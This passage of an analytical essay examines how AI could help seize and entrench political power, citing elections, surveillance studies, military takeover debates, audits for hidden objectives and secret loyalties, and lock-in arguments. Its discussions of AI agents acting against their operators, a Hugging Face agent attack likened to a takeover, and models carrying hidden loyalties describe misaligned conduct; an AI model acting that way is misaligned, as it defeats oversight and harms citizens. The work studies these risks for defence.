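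Evidence from actual elections is limited and mixed. In Hungary in 2026, pro-government campaigners spread large numbers of AI-generated videos, but Orbán lost heavily. In Romania in 2024, nobody could show how many votes the TikTok campaign for Georgescu had changed. On present evidence, AI makes political persuasion cheaper and somewhat more effective, but it did not clearly cause any of the captured elections described earlier.

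Access to persuasive AI may matter more than how persuasive it is. If every party can use the same systems, their efforts partly cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies supplying the systems would then gain influence, because they decide which positions the AI will argue for. This control is a mild form of the exclusive access that worries Davidson and colleagues. Cheap AI persuasion could also help small charities and poorly funded opposition groups, which now struggle to pay for campaigners.

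### The sceptics' case

Jake Steckler, a former US Army company commander, doubts that AI could overthrow a government by force. It would need to have that goal and be physically able to defeat or deter armies, and humans would have to be careless enough to give it the opportunity. It could try to take over existing weapons, manufacture its own, or persuade and threaten military leaders into standing down.

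He argues that the existing weapons are a poor target. The United States has more than 2 million troops and roughly 750 bases abroad, and most of their equipment is physically secured, needs human operators and isn't connected to the internet. His own company had about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms. He says AI agents could have disabled almost none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid.

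Steckler also doesn't expect the army to hand its work to AI quickly. Some American cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, decades after machine guns had made mounted cavalry obsolete, and the country's nuclear forces used 8-inch floppy disks until 2019. He accepts that a superintelligence might overcome any one of these obstacles but thinks it is unlikely to overcome them all.

The strength of that argument depends on whether the obstacles are independent. If an AI had to overcome five independent obstacles, with a 50% chance at each, it would succeed about 3% of the time. But a system clever enough to overcome the first might well be clever enough to overcome the rest, and then the overall chance would be much closer to 50%. Having several alternative routes would also raise the overall chance.

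Christiano is far more worried. He argues that the Hugging Face attack followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome or aim for complete control. He expects AI to have advantages in hacking, politics and persuasion, drones and robots, and new weapons. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), he sees a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. This forecast is about AI's capabilities, whereas Steckler's examples bear more on how soon armies would give AI the means to use them.

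Both men are discussing AI that acts against the wishes of the people who run it. The argument that AI could enable a coup does not depend on this. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* doubts that AI is about to act on motives of its own, but accepts that governments and criminals can do terrible damage with it.

Some of the obstacles Steckler describes are smaller when a human leader is in charge. The leader supplies the motive. A president does not have to break into a base, because the guards already take orders from the government. A president can also push for automation through budgets and appointments instead of waiting for the army to be careless. The scenario Davidson and colleagues describe also requires only part of the army to automate.

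His evidence about slow procurement still counts against the first three military paths. It gives less reassurance about a rapid secret build-up, which would bypass the army's usual suppliers, and almost none about elected leaders who take over institutions one at a time. The strongest reply to Davidson and colleagues is therefore that legislators will have many chances to set limits if armies take decades to automate. But an arms race or a war could make armies automate much faster than they replaced horses.

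### Safeguards

Davidson and colleagues want developers to train AI to refuse, as soldiers sometimes do, to help with coups. Training alone would not be enough, because a single request made as part of a coup may look harmless. Lobbying is legal, for example, and someone looking for security flaws may intend to fix them. Davidson and colleagues therefore also want companies to keep records of how AI is used and look for patterns across many sessions.

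A model's refusals also protect nobody if a leader can use a version that doesn't refuse. Developers already make such versions for research, so Davidson and colleagues want companies to restrict access to them, require several people's approval to use them, or stop making them.

Independent auditors looking for secret loyalties would need to see how a company built its AI. In a 2025 experiment, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden objective and asked teams to find it. Teams that could examine the training data succeeded, and a team that could only question the model failed. Companies could make tampering harder by dividing the work among separate teams and regularly checking that nobody has altered the finished model. An audit might still fail if the company's AI was much better at hiding a loyalty than the auditors' AI was at finding one.

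Armies could also buy AI from several independent developers, so that one compromised product could not control every weapon. This protection would be weaker than it looked if those developers had all used the same company's AI to design their products. Davidson and colleagues also recommend that no single person should be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup.

Their remedy for exclusive access is to share advanced AI more widely, including with legislators, auditors and the public where this is safe. Sharing hacking or weapons capabilities with the public would create other dangers, so for these capabilities they propose close government oversight and access for several bodies instead of one office. Lawmakers with good AI advisers of their own would be harder to outmanoeuvre, even if they never had access to the most dangerous systems.

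### What developers tell their models

Some developers have written rules about this. Anthropic trains its Claude models to follow a document it calls a constitution. The January 2026 version forbids Claude to help any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, the armed forces or the economy. Anthropic explains that such seizures have historically needed many people's cooperation, and it asks Claude to refuse as one of those people might, even if Anthropic makes the request.

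For less extreme cases, the constitution asks Claude to judge whether someone is gaining power by a fair process, whether courts, elections or a free press can still hold that person to account, and whether the person is acting openly. These questions would catch many of the steps that look lawful but let governments capture courts. To answer them, though, Claude would have to settle matters on which constitutional lawyers disagree. Anthropic says the constitution covers its main, generally available models and that some specialised models do not fully fit it, so the public cannot assume that every system the company supplies follows the same rules.

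OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. In 2025 the company added a commitment not to let anyone use its models to persecute people, carry out mass surveillance or erode participation in civic processes. The commitment overlaps with the danger of a coup but focuses mainly on the people a government might harm. Outsiders can learn what each company intends from its published rules, but they still need tests to find out whether its models comply.

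### When the leader can remove the safeguards

Davidson and colleagues concede that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections on the way to seizing power. A company's management can change its rules, and a government with a large majority can change the law. El Salvador's Assembly ended the limit on presidential re-election in a single day, and it could have repealed a rule about AI procurement about as easily.

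They still expect the safeguards to help, partly because removing some of them requires more than one party's consent. A government cannot rewrite a supplier's contract terms alone, and other powerful people would lose by giving up their own access or their right to information. But a government can threaten a supplier or switch to a more compliant one, so contract terms would protect best if all the leading developers insisted on similar ones.

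Davidson and colleagues also think that many leaders are opportunists who would never plan a coup but might take power if doing so were easy. Modest obstacles could deter these leaders, but not one who was determined from the start. Since nobody knows who will be in a position to seize power, even powerful people have a reason to support limits now.

The protections will be easiest to defend while governments and companies still depend on people who could object. If a president tried to cancel the audits today, officials could leak the plan, engineers could resign and officers could refuse to use the unaudited systems. If the president had already replaced most of those people with loyal AI, few people would be left to resist.

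## Whether AI would make seized power harder to undo

A group that seized power with AI's help would still have to keep it. Mass protest and soldiers' disobedience are among the remedies that have ended past regimes, and AI would probably weaken some remedies much more than others. The evidence is also stronger for some than for others. Economists have measured how facial recognition affects protest in China, for example, but no government has yet replaced its soldiers with machines.

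### Protest and strikes

Police can use AI against protesters before or after they gather. The Signal (2023) describes how the Russian authorities first used facial recognition to find and detain people who had already demonstrated. After the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, they began to intercept people on their way to protests. Arrests after a protest make the next one riskier to join. Interceptions also stop a crowd from forming, so people who would have joined never learn how many others agree with them.

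The best measurements come from China in the 2010s. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, combined records of 9,267 incidents of local unrest with nearly 3 million government purchasing contracts (figures from ScienceBlog's *MIT Study Reveals How AI Helps China’s Authoritarian Regime Stay in Control*). Local governments bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest, and these purchases reduced later unrest. Unrest might have been falling in these places anyway, so the researchers also looked at weather that usually brings people onto the streets. This weather led to less unrest where the authorities had bought more of the technology than where they had bought less. The purchases also helped China's AI companies innovate, and MIT News describes a cycle in which the companies' better products then make repression easier.

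Surveillance has been less effective against protests that spread across a country. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, describe China's health codes, which marked people green, yellow or red during the covid pandemic and determined whether they could travel. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to keep them from a protest. Such abuses added to public anger about lockdowns, and in November demonstrators in several cities held up blank sheets of paper. The government dropped most of its restrictions on 7 December, a much smaller concession than giving up power, and it detained some of the protesters.

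Iran had installed AI-driven street cameras to catch women who broke its dress code, but millions of people joined protests across all 31 provinces in January 2026. The regime still depended on people who were willing to shoot. It survived because armed men fired on the crowds, killing perhaps more than 30,000 people, by Anastasopoulos and Lian's account.

Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that prediction is inherently limited because serious opponents are rare. Suppose the police scan a million people, ten of whom are serious opponents, with a system that correctly classifies 99% of opponents and 99% of everyone else. It will probably flag all ten, but it will also flag about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one flag in a thousand will be correct. A stricter threshold would flag fewer innocent people but miss more serious opponents.

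Their conclusion that no amount of computing power can solve this problem is too strong. If the error rate among innocent people fell to 0.01%, the system would flag only about 100 of them, and the police could easily investigate all 110 people flagged. AI could also review the flags instead of human analysts, though it would repeat the first system's mistakes if it had the same blind spots. False alarms restrain a regime only if it minds punishing innocent people. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* describes how China has used biometric data, phone tracking and risk scores against the Uyghur population as a whole in Xinjiang.

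Rulers face a harder problem when frightened people hide what they think. In a study quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), the political scientist Eddie Yang tested AI censorship with Chinese data. The AI was less accurate where there had been more censorship and repression, because people's behaviour then revealed less about their views. Its accuracy fell most in crises, when people suddenly said what they thought, so its warnings could be least reliable when a ruler most needed them. Adding more data did not easily solve the problem.

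A strike puts pressure on a government by stopping work, so strikes would be less effective if machines could do the work instead. That may soon be true of some office work. Robots cannot yet replace dockers and power workers, so these workers still have most of their leverage.

### Digital repression and regime survival

Broader figures show that digital repression is spreading, but not how much of the increase is due to AI. Feldstein and Joshi (2026), in *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, report that the average country's digital repression score rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025. They think AI is a big part of the reason, because falling costs mean poorer governments can now afford tools that only a few repressive states once had. But the score also reflects internet shutdowns and censorship, which governments can carry out without AI.

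Dictatorships also seem to last longer than they used to. According to Democracy Digest, Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright found that the typical dictatorship lasted about ten years between 1946 and 2000 and has lasted nearly 25 years since. They attribute part of the increase to digital tools. However, many weaker dictatorships fell around the end of the Cold War, leaving a more durable group, so the average would have risen even if technology had changed nothing.

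Figures on how dictatorships fell help show how far improved surveillance could help them survive. In *1984 finally has arrived*, Kling quotes a count of 44 autocracies that fell, ten to protests and 19 to elections. If surveillance had stopped all ten protest movements and done nothing else, 23% fewer autocracies would have fallen. The effect could have been larger, because many of the elections followed mass protests.

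### Watching officials or replacing them

Autocrats often have to choose between capable subordinates and loyal ones, in civilian government as well as in the army. Political scientists call this the *loyalty-competence trade-off*. A minister who runs the economy well may look like a better president, so rulers tend to promote loyal people of modest ability, and their governments make worse decisions as a result. Either choice helps the ruler's opponents, because a government of less able loyalists may mishandle a crisis, and capable subordinates could remove him.

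The political scientist Seva Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2026 that AI gives autocrats two ways to reduce the danger posed by talented subordinates. Autocrats can use AI to watch these subordinates more closely, or they can give the subordinates' work to AI.

Their main example of monitoring is Zero Trust, a Chinese anti-corruption system that cross-referenced more than 150 government databases. Chen's *Is China’s corruption-busting AI system ‘Zero Trust’ being turned off* reports that it flagged 8,721 officials for offences such as embezzlement and nepotism, although only 30 counties and cities used it. Humans made every final decision, partly because the system could not explain well why it had flagged someone, according to Futurism's *Did it work too well?*. In 2019, local governments began to roll Zero Trust back under pressure from the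 officials it monitored.

Officials in an established dictatorship thus got rid of a system that threatened them. They may not be able to do so again, since China's leaders have returned to the idea of using AI to detect corruption. Xi Jinping called for new anti-corruption tools in January 2025, and new guidelines followed, according to The Standard's *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding*. That month, investigators in Zhejiang province detained an administrator, Feng Jiang, after AI flagged suspicious tenders. OECD's *AI System Uncovers Corruption in Public Bidding in Zhejiang, China* (2026) records several verified cases of bribery and bid-rigging there.

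All these cases concern corruption, which leaves payments and contracts that software can compare. Disloyalty leaves fewer traces. But Nagawa (2026) warns in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* that AI can now combine records that governments used to keep in separate systems, so illiberal leaders can identify large numbers of officials they consider disloyal. Civil servants have been able to resist abuses partly because politicians could not see everything they did. Nagawa wants stronger legal protection for officials, which would have to be in place before such a leader took office.

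Replacing officials has not gone as far. Margarita Simonyan, head of the Russian broadcaster RT, has said that some of its presenters do not exist and that the police therefore will not search their homes. An artificial presenter also cannot walk into a live broadcast with an anti-war sign, as the Russian television editor Marina Ovsyannikova did in 2022. Russia's digital development minister said in 2025 that AI could replace half of the country's officials. In 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents would take over half of the federal government's operations within two years, but neither statement shows that AI can do the work.

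Soldiers will be harder to replace with AI than presenters. Lian (2026) points out in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that surveillance does not enforce a dictator's orders by itself, and that the people who do can shirk, defect or disobey. In Bangladesh in 2024, the army told Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina that its soldiers would not enforce a curfew on protesters, and she fled the country. With better surveillance, she might have learned earlier which officers were wavering, but she would still have needed other officers to arrest them.

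### The engineers as a new palace guard

Gunitsky and Schneier doubt that either way out can free a ruler from depending on people. He would still need engineers to build, maintain and retrain the AI, and their work would be too technical for him to check. Gunitsky and Schneier call these engineers "digital praetorians", after the guards who protected Rome's emperors and once auctioned the empire. An engineer who had made a deal with a rival could delay a warning by a few hours or make a recognition system fail on the day of a mutiny, and the ruler might never find out why.

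Russia's government already makes concessions to IT specialists. When they began to leave after the invasion of Ukraine, it offered them deferments from conscription and subsidised mortgages, and exempted their firms from taxes. Seven months later, it spared IT workers from mobilisation. A regime may need only a few engineers, but it cannot know in advance which ones, so it has to keep the whole profession content.

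These engineers would probably be less able than a disobedient army to undo a seizure of power, because a few hundred specialists are easier to watch and reward than a few hundred thousand soldiers. If they did abandon a ruler, they would most likely do so for another ruler, as the praetorians did, which would not give citizens control of the state. Fear of the engineers could still lead a ruler to share some of his power.

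The argument also depends on AI continuing to need engineers. Gunitsky expects that it will for the foreseeable future, but some AI researchers think fully autonomous systems will arrive soon. If AI could repair and retrain itself, engineers would have less leverage. The ruler would then depend on the AI having no secret loyalty to someone else.

### Rivals, heirs and foreign states

AI could make it harder for members of the ruling group to conspire. As Svolik explained, secrecy already makes a dictator's allies hesitate to rebel. If the dictator can read their messages while they cannot read his, he gains a further advantage over them. But his allies can expect this, so they have reason to object before he installs such a system. The officials watched by Zero Trust objected after it was running.

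AI could matter more for what a dictator's heirs do after his death than for whether the regime survives it, because dictatorships already survive nearly all such deaths. Spain's dictatorship ended because Franco's chosen successor did not want to continue it. A ruler could deny his heir that choice by leaving the police and the courts under AI systems that would follow the ruler's instructions indefinitely.

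Foreign states might gain leverage at first, because most autocracies cannot build the most advanced AI themselves. The American companies OpenAI and Oracle will operate the UAE's largest AI data centre. In June 2026 the American government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company switched them off for everyone until the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. A similar order could disable part of a foreign government overnight. A ruler can avoid this risk by running freely available models on his own computers, but they are usually less capable.

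In the longer run, AI could either preserve or destroy the balance of power between states. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes three views among experts. One group thinks the first state to develop superintelligence could easily disarm all the others. Another expects AI to take over much human work without letting any state dominate the rest. A third expects nobody to keep control of superintelligence. Foreign pressure would stop being a remedy for seized power only if the first group is right, and even then, Amadori and colleagues note, the winning state might not remain stable internally.

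### The argument for permanent lock-in

*AGI and lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that AI could make a regime last for millions of years. It assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. Forethought's 2023 edition sets out the argument in three steps.

The first step is to preserve the regime's goals unchanged. People forget, reinterpret or reject what earlier generations wanted. Computers can detect and repair errors in a digital record, and a regime could keep copies in many places. It could also store an AI system that understood the original goals, then consult it about situations the founders had not foreseen.

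The second step is to ensure the AI systems running the regime keep pursuing those goals. Nobody yet knows how to do this reliably. Finnveden and colleagues think a solution is achievable, but an AI's goals might still drift as it learns. The regime could guard against this by restarting an unchanged copy for important decisions or by having several systems vote. For example, if each system has a 1% chance of deciding wrongly, the chance that most of them are wrong is about 0.03% with three systems and 0.001% with five. These figures hold only if the systems' mistakes are independent, and copies with similar training may all make the same mistake.

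The third step is to stop anyone from interfering. If the regime kept copies of the AI in many places, no local disaster or sabotage could destroy it. If the regime dominated the economy, it could build loyal AI systems that far outnumbered its opponents. It would need enough surveillance to prevent people from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival power of similar strength, but it would not need to control everything they did.

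The argument depends most on the regime having no outside rivals. Finnveden and colleagues assume that most of the world's powers have agreed to create the regime, or that it already has uncontested military and economic dominance. A dictator with a perfectly loyal AI police force in one country could still lose a war. He would also have to keep up with his neighbours' technology, which could force him to change the systems he wanted to preserve.

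Someone would also have to want such a regime. Finnveden and colleagues accept that perhaps almost nobody would choose to create an institution that its founders could not later change. If several people seized power together, they would have to agree on which goals to store and who could amend them. Each founder could use those rules to cheat the others, so they would mistrust each other while setting up the regime, as members of ruling groups do today.

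The philosopher William MacAskill has since broadened the argument in a 2025 essay, *Persistent Path-Dependence*, which considers how early choices could have lasting effects even without a single all-powerful regime, for example because people live much longer or technological change slows down. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. At that pace, a country that voted every four years would see about forty years' worth of technological progress between elections. Voters and courts could lose much of their power to correct a seizure before their next chance to act.

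They want governments to prepare while power is still divided. For example, democratic countries could each host some of the data centres and chip production that advanced AI needs, and many organisations could have access to the best systems. This would preserve outside rivals, and the lock-in argument is weaker when such rivals exist.

### Two scenarios for citizens

*AI and democracy* (Page, 2026) describes a bad scenario and a good one. The bad one starts with East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, which towards the end used about 90,000 employees and 190,000 informants to watch 16 million people, or one watcher for roughly every 60 inhabitants. A government could instead assign an AI agent to every citizen to monitor conversations and report early signs of disloyalty. CNAS (2020) made a similar point about the labour surveillance requires, before today's AI systems existed. Surveillance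 on a large scale can still fail to protect a government, as the Stasi failed to save East Germany's when crowds filled the streets in 1989.

In Page's good scenario, citizens use AI to check politicians' claims, compare them with earlier statements and follow how public money is spent. Brazilian activists began doing some of this in 2016 with Rosie, software that searched members of parliament's expenses for suspicious claims and published what it found. Page also cites an experiment with about 3,000 participants, who learned more about political questions when they used AI to investigate them. Ordinary internet searches produced about the same gains, so AI may make this work easier without making voters much better informed than they could be by searching the internet.

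Feldstein and Joshi give examples of technology helping to remove governments. They credit new channels outside the state-controlled media with contributing to Orbán's defeat in Hungary, and describe how young protesters in Nepal and Bangladesh organised through smartphones and social media. These examples provide little evidence about AI in particular, but they show that governments' opponents have also benefited from new technology.

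Better information helps only if someone can still act on it. AI might have helped Venezuela's opposition check its tally sheets in hours in 2024, but the judges and generals would still have sided with Maduro. In Malawi, where the judges were independent, the same help could have shortened the court case over the 2019 election.

AI can also make official decisions harder to challenge. Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism* describes a study by Jeba Sania, Marta Ziosi and Fazl Barez, who found that officials can evade oversight more easily when they use systems whose reasoning nobody can explain. A judge who asks why the police put someone on a watch list may learn only that the software gave that person a high score.

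Page's good scenario requires AI that serves the person using it, and competition that stops a few companies from shaping everyone's information. A government that has just seized power would have strong reason to attack both. It could require licences for AI services or order companies to report users who ask about protests. Citizens therefore have most to gain from such AI before a seizure and in the first months afterwards.

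### What this does to the reversal rate

AI could affect all three parts of the reversal rate (the early rate, the speed of entrenchment and the floor), but the evidence is much stronger for the speed than for the floor.

| Possible effect of AI | Part of the rate | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition suppresses local protest | Faster entrenchment | Measured in China |
| Monitoring exposes disloyal officials | Faster entrenchment | Works for corruption; little evidence on disloyalty |
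| AI replaces officials | Faster entrenchment, then a lower floor | A few narrow uses and many announcements |
| AI replaces soldiers and engineers | Lower floor | None yet |
| AI binds a ruler's heirs | Lower floor | None yet |
| One state disarms all its rivals | Lower floor | None yet |
| Citizens and courts use AI to check rulers | Higher early rate, slower entrenchment | Useful tools, with no measured effect on seizures |

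Helping citizens and courts early could make a seizure of power much less likely to last. With fast entrenchment (k = 0.4) and a floor of 0.02, a seizure had a 22% chance of lasting fifty years. If better tools for citizens and courts doubled the early rate of reversal from 0.2 to 0.4, that chance would fall to 14%. If AI had meanwhile cut the floor to 0.002, the same doubling would lower the chance from 55% to 33%.

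A ruler who wanted to reduce the floor would have to deal with every remedy that contributes to it. Suppose the early remedies have gone, the floor is 0.02, and the ruler's death accounts for 0.0024 of it. The regime would then have a 37% chance of lasting another fifty years. Removing the risk from the ruler's death would raise this only to 41%, because his allies, his soldiers and foreign states could still bring him down. If AI also removed nearly all of those dangers, leaving a floor of 0.002, the chance would be 90%. The regime would still not be locked in, because lock-in requires a floor of zero.

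## Political attacks compared with cyber intrusions and pandemics

The companies that build the most advanced AI already test it for some dangers. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) reports that their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, counts three as agreed: weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks and AI that acts on its own. Seizures of power are not among them, so a developer deciding how firmly to refuse help with one has to compare it with dangers that are. The developer can accept some mistakes and learn from them if seizures resemble network intrusions, but it has to prevent nearly all seizures if they resemble pandemics.

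The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already treats difficulty of reversal as one mark of a systemic risk, as Chin notes. Chin's own scheme describes each risk by seven features, such as intent and reach, but reversibility is not one of them.

### Why the defender has to survive

According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), society should expect advanced AI to cause some incidents even with safeguards, so it also needs ways to absorb the damage, recover and adapt. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) applies the same stages to biological attacks and cyberattacks. All of these stages require the defender to survive the attack.

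Computer security offers the most developed case for this approach. Lohn (2025) collects nine arguments that defenders have the advantage in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*. Defenders design the network, so they can limit the worst an intruder could do, for example by keeping secure backups, manual controls or paper ballots. They can monitor their own machines and shut them down. They also outnumber attackers and share what they learn, so an attack that works against one company soon stops working against many others.

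Lohn lists these alongside nine arguments that favour attackers and does not say which side wins. CSET, the Georgetown University centre where he works, thinks defenders could gain more from AI than attackers, but calls this "far from guaranteed".

Defenders can keep up with a large increase in cyberattacks by making modest improvements, provided somebody is in a position to make them. Suppose a network has six independent layers of defence, each of which stops nine attacks in ten, so that one attack in a million gets through. If AI lets attackers launch ten times as many attacks, a seventh layer that works equally well brings the number of intrusions back to where it was. Real layers often share a weakness, so the benefit would be smaller.

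A seizure of power gives the attacker most of the defenders' advantages. The new ruler designs the system because he writes the election law, and he monitors it because he controls the police. He also has the treasury to pay for both. Lohn's list includes the argument that attackers are illegitimate, but a usurper whose judges have approved the takeover can prosecute the people who try to reverse it.

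Legal limits put defensive AI at a further disadvantage. Otto and SammyDMartin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, point out that AI working for law-abiding owners must obey the law, while an attacker's AI can break it. An AI police force, for example, could act only after somebody had committed a crime, so it could not stop an attacker who took power legally. They are writing about AI takeover, but legal limits would also weaken a defense against political capture by people. In El Salvador after May 2021, a defensive system that obeyed the courts would have obeyed judges chosen by Nayib Bukele's allies.

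Otto and SammyDMartin also propose a "single domain theorem", under which the whole defence fails if attackers can win in any one area that is enough for a takeover. This is true by definition, since they consider only such areas, but it leaves open which areas those are. Their table of offence and defence covers biology, computer networks, information, physical security and the economy, but has no row for courts, elections or the loyalty of armies.

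The difference between surviving and not surviving grows over many attacks. As an invented example, suppose a victim in working order has a 5% chance each year of suffering a successful attack. If repairs take ten days, it is out of action about 0.1% of the time. If they take a year, the share is about 5%, and if they take sixteen and a half years, as the return to an elected president did in Chile, it is 45%. If repair is impossible, the first successful attack puts the victim out of action permanently, and there is a 92% chance that this happens within fifty years. Defenders can improve these odds by learning from each attack, but only if they recover.

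### NotPetya, COVID-19 and Chile

On 27 June 2017, hackers whom the American and British governments identified as Russian military officers released a program called NotPetya through an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It spread from machine to machine on its own and scrambled their disks. It displayed a ransom demand, but paying was useless because the hackers had no way to restore the files. The White House put the total damage at about $10 billion.

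After the NotPetya cyberattack, the Danish shipping company Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days, according to its chairman, and lost up to $300 million. Recovery nearly took much longer. About 150 servers held the records of who could use what on the network, and each served as a backup for the others. Andy Greenberg reported in *Wired* in 2018 that NotPetya wiped all of them except one in Ghana, which a power cut had taken offline. Staff flew the surviving copy to Britain. Rebuilding the rest of Maersk's software took almost two months.

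Attackers can also damage the means of recovery in a computer network, and many ransomware gangs look for the backups first. But even without the copy in Ghana, Maersk's managers would have kept the authority to rebuild the network.

Some cyber losses are permanent. In 2015 the American government disclosed that hackers had taken the background-check records of 21.5 million people, including 5.6 million sets of fingerprints, which cannot be replaced. Lohn notes that people who call the effects of cyberattacks small and reversible may underestimate this kind of spying.

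COVID-19 did far more permanent damage. The World Health Organization estimated that 14.9 million more people died in 2020 and 2021 than would have in normal years. Scientists still developed a vaccine quickly. Chinese researchers published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020, and Britain gave the first vaccination outside a trial on 8 December. World output fell by about 3% in 2020 and passed its 2019 level in 2021. Recovery was uneven, since fewer than one in ten people in the poorest countries had received a dose by the end of 2021.

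Chile after 1973 is the political case, because its seizure succeeded, lasted and then ended, so the whole recovery is on record.

| | NotPetya, 2017 | COVID-19 | Chile's coup, 1973 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the loss replaceable? | Mostly: machines, software and backed-up files | Output yes, lives no | Offices and rights yes; lives and lost years no |
| Does the remedy survive? | Yes, though Maersk's last backup survived by luck | Yes: governments, laboratories and hospitals kept working under strain | Mostly not: the junta closed Congress and banned parties, and the courts rarely acted |
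| Can outsiders help? | Yes, with the victim's consent | Yes, with vaccines, money and staff | Only through pressure, refuge and support for the opposition |
| Does the damage spread unaided? | Yes, within hours | Yes, for years, with new variants | No: people have to keep enforcing it |
| How long does recovery take? | Ten days for most machines, about two months for the rest | Eleven months to a vaccine; world output back within two years | Sixteen and a half years to an elected president, fifteen more to remove unelected senators |

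No case is the worst by every measure. Chile's recovery took about 600 times as long as the first ten days of Maersk's recovery, but the pandemic killed several thousand times as many people as the dictatorship did. Much of that gap comes from comparing the whole world with one country. The dictatorship killed about 0.03% of Chile's roughly 10 million people. The pandemic's excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 were about 0.19% of the world's population, roughly six times that share.

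All three examples are severe for their kind. Using South Korea's six hours of martial law in 2024 as the political example would have made political attacks look easier to repair than NotPetya, while using North Korea, where one family has ruled since 1948, would have made them look impossible to repair. How hard the damage is to repair therefore varies more among political attacks than between the three kinds of attack, and this is the main difficulty in ranking political attacks against the other two.

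### The case for grouping them with pandemics

Nobody appears to have argued in print that political attacks should be classed with pandemics, so the case must draw on related work. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how AI companies use their own systems, comes closest. It treats AI-enabled coups as a direct threat to national security and to society's resilience. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues warn in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that some harms from AI may become irreversible if they go unchecked even briefly. Their example is the labour market, but the description fits a seizure of power well.

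Delay makes both pandemics and political attacks more damaging. If infections double every three days, they grow fivefold in a week. Britain's official COVID-19 inquiry reported in November 2025 that, according to modelling, a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England in the first wave. Soldiers who hesitate during a coup face a similar problem.

Speed matters after a seizure of power because delay mainly helps the attacker. Delay in a pandemic increases the damage, but it usually leaves the government as able to act as before. A late lockdown still slows infections, and the defenders' position eventually improves as scientists develop vaccines and survivors gain some immunity.

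COVID-19 left most governments in place. South Korea held a parliamentary election in April 2020, with the highest turnout for such a vote in 28 years. Some leaders used the emergency to gain power. In March 2020, Hungary's parliament allowed Viktor Orbán to rule by decree under a state of emergency, without setting an end date. It lifted the state of emergency in June. In such cases, the damage to institutions came from how politicians used the pandemic.

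A much deadlier disease could kill a state's defenders. In 1520 smallpox killed the Aztec ruler Cuitláhuac and many of his commanders while they were preparing for a Spanish attack, and their capital fell the next year. An engineered pathogen might do something similar to a modern state. Governments have survived the pandemics in living memory, but they might not survive the kinds that worry planners most.

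Also unlike a pandemic, a seizure of power lasts only if people go on enforcing it. A virus spreads whether or not anyone wants it to. If machines took over the enforcement, a seizure of power would be more like a pandemic.

The strongest similarity between seizures of power and pandemics is that both kill people. A developer who cares mostly about deaths would give the highest priority to biological weapons, since even Chile's dictatorship killed a smaller share of its people than COVID-19 killed of the world's population. Seizures of power would worry a developer more if they cared mostly about whether a society can still correct its mistakes. People disagree over classification partly because they disagree about which matters more, the deaths or the lost ability to correct mistakes.

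### The case for grouping them with cyber intrusions

Bernardi and colleagues come closest to comparing political attacks with cyber intrusions, although they don't rank them by how hard they are to repair. They divide society's responses to harmful AI into three kinds: making a harmful use harder to attempt, reducing its immediate harm if someone attempts it, and limiting the consequences afterwards. They apply these categories to election manipulation and cyberattacks on infrastructure in the same table. For a manipulated election, the third kind of response is an investigation or, in extreme cases, a new vote. For an attack on the power grid, it is backup equipment and a plan for rapid repair.

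Bernardi and colleagues cite Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia as countries that have rerun elections. But in the attack they describe, fake videos and tailored messages mislead voters, and nobody has yet captured the institutions that would order a new vote. Those institutions had not been captured in Malawi in 2020, but they had been in Venezuela in 2024.

About half of all coup attempts fail within a week, and about half of the finished democratic declines that V-Dem has counted since 1900 turned around soon afterwards. The two figures cover different events, because many of the declines involved no coup. If they applied to the same attacks, only about a quarter of attempts would cause lasting damage. Even with that limitation, they show that lasting damage is not the usual result.

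A quarter is still a high rate by the standards of computer security. If one in four companies that discovered an intruder lost control of its network for many years, few would connect anything important to the internet. A coup that collapses on the first night resembles an intrusion that a firewall blocked, so it provides little evidence about how well people can repair the damage from a successful one. That evidence has to come from seizures of power that succeeded, which take years to reverse, whereas networks take weeks to restore.

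Political attacks and cyber intrusions may become more alike as institutions replace people with AI. Lohn observes that people are often the weak point in a network but also make it more resilient, because a hacker cannot directly control them. An organisation that replaces staff with AI gives an intruder more to control, and its remaining staff may forget how to work without the AI. Lohn's example is a self-driving car with no steering wheel, which nobody could drive by hand after an attack. Armies and governments that replace people with machines lose a similar protection against a seizure of power. A severe cyberattack on an automated government could then also be a seizure of power, and restoring the files would not settle who was in charge.

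### A place that changes with time

A third answer is that political attacks have no fixed place relative to cyber intrusions and pandemics, because how hard a seizure of power is to undo depends on how long it has lasted and whether free countries remain outside its reach. No published work appears to set out this answer in full, but much of the evidence points towards it.

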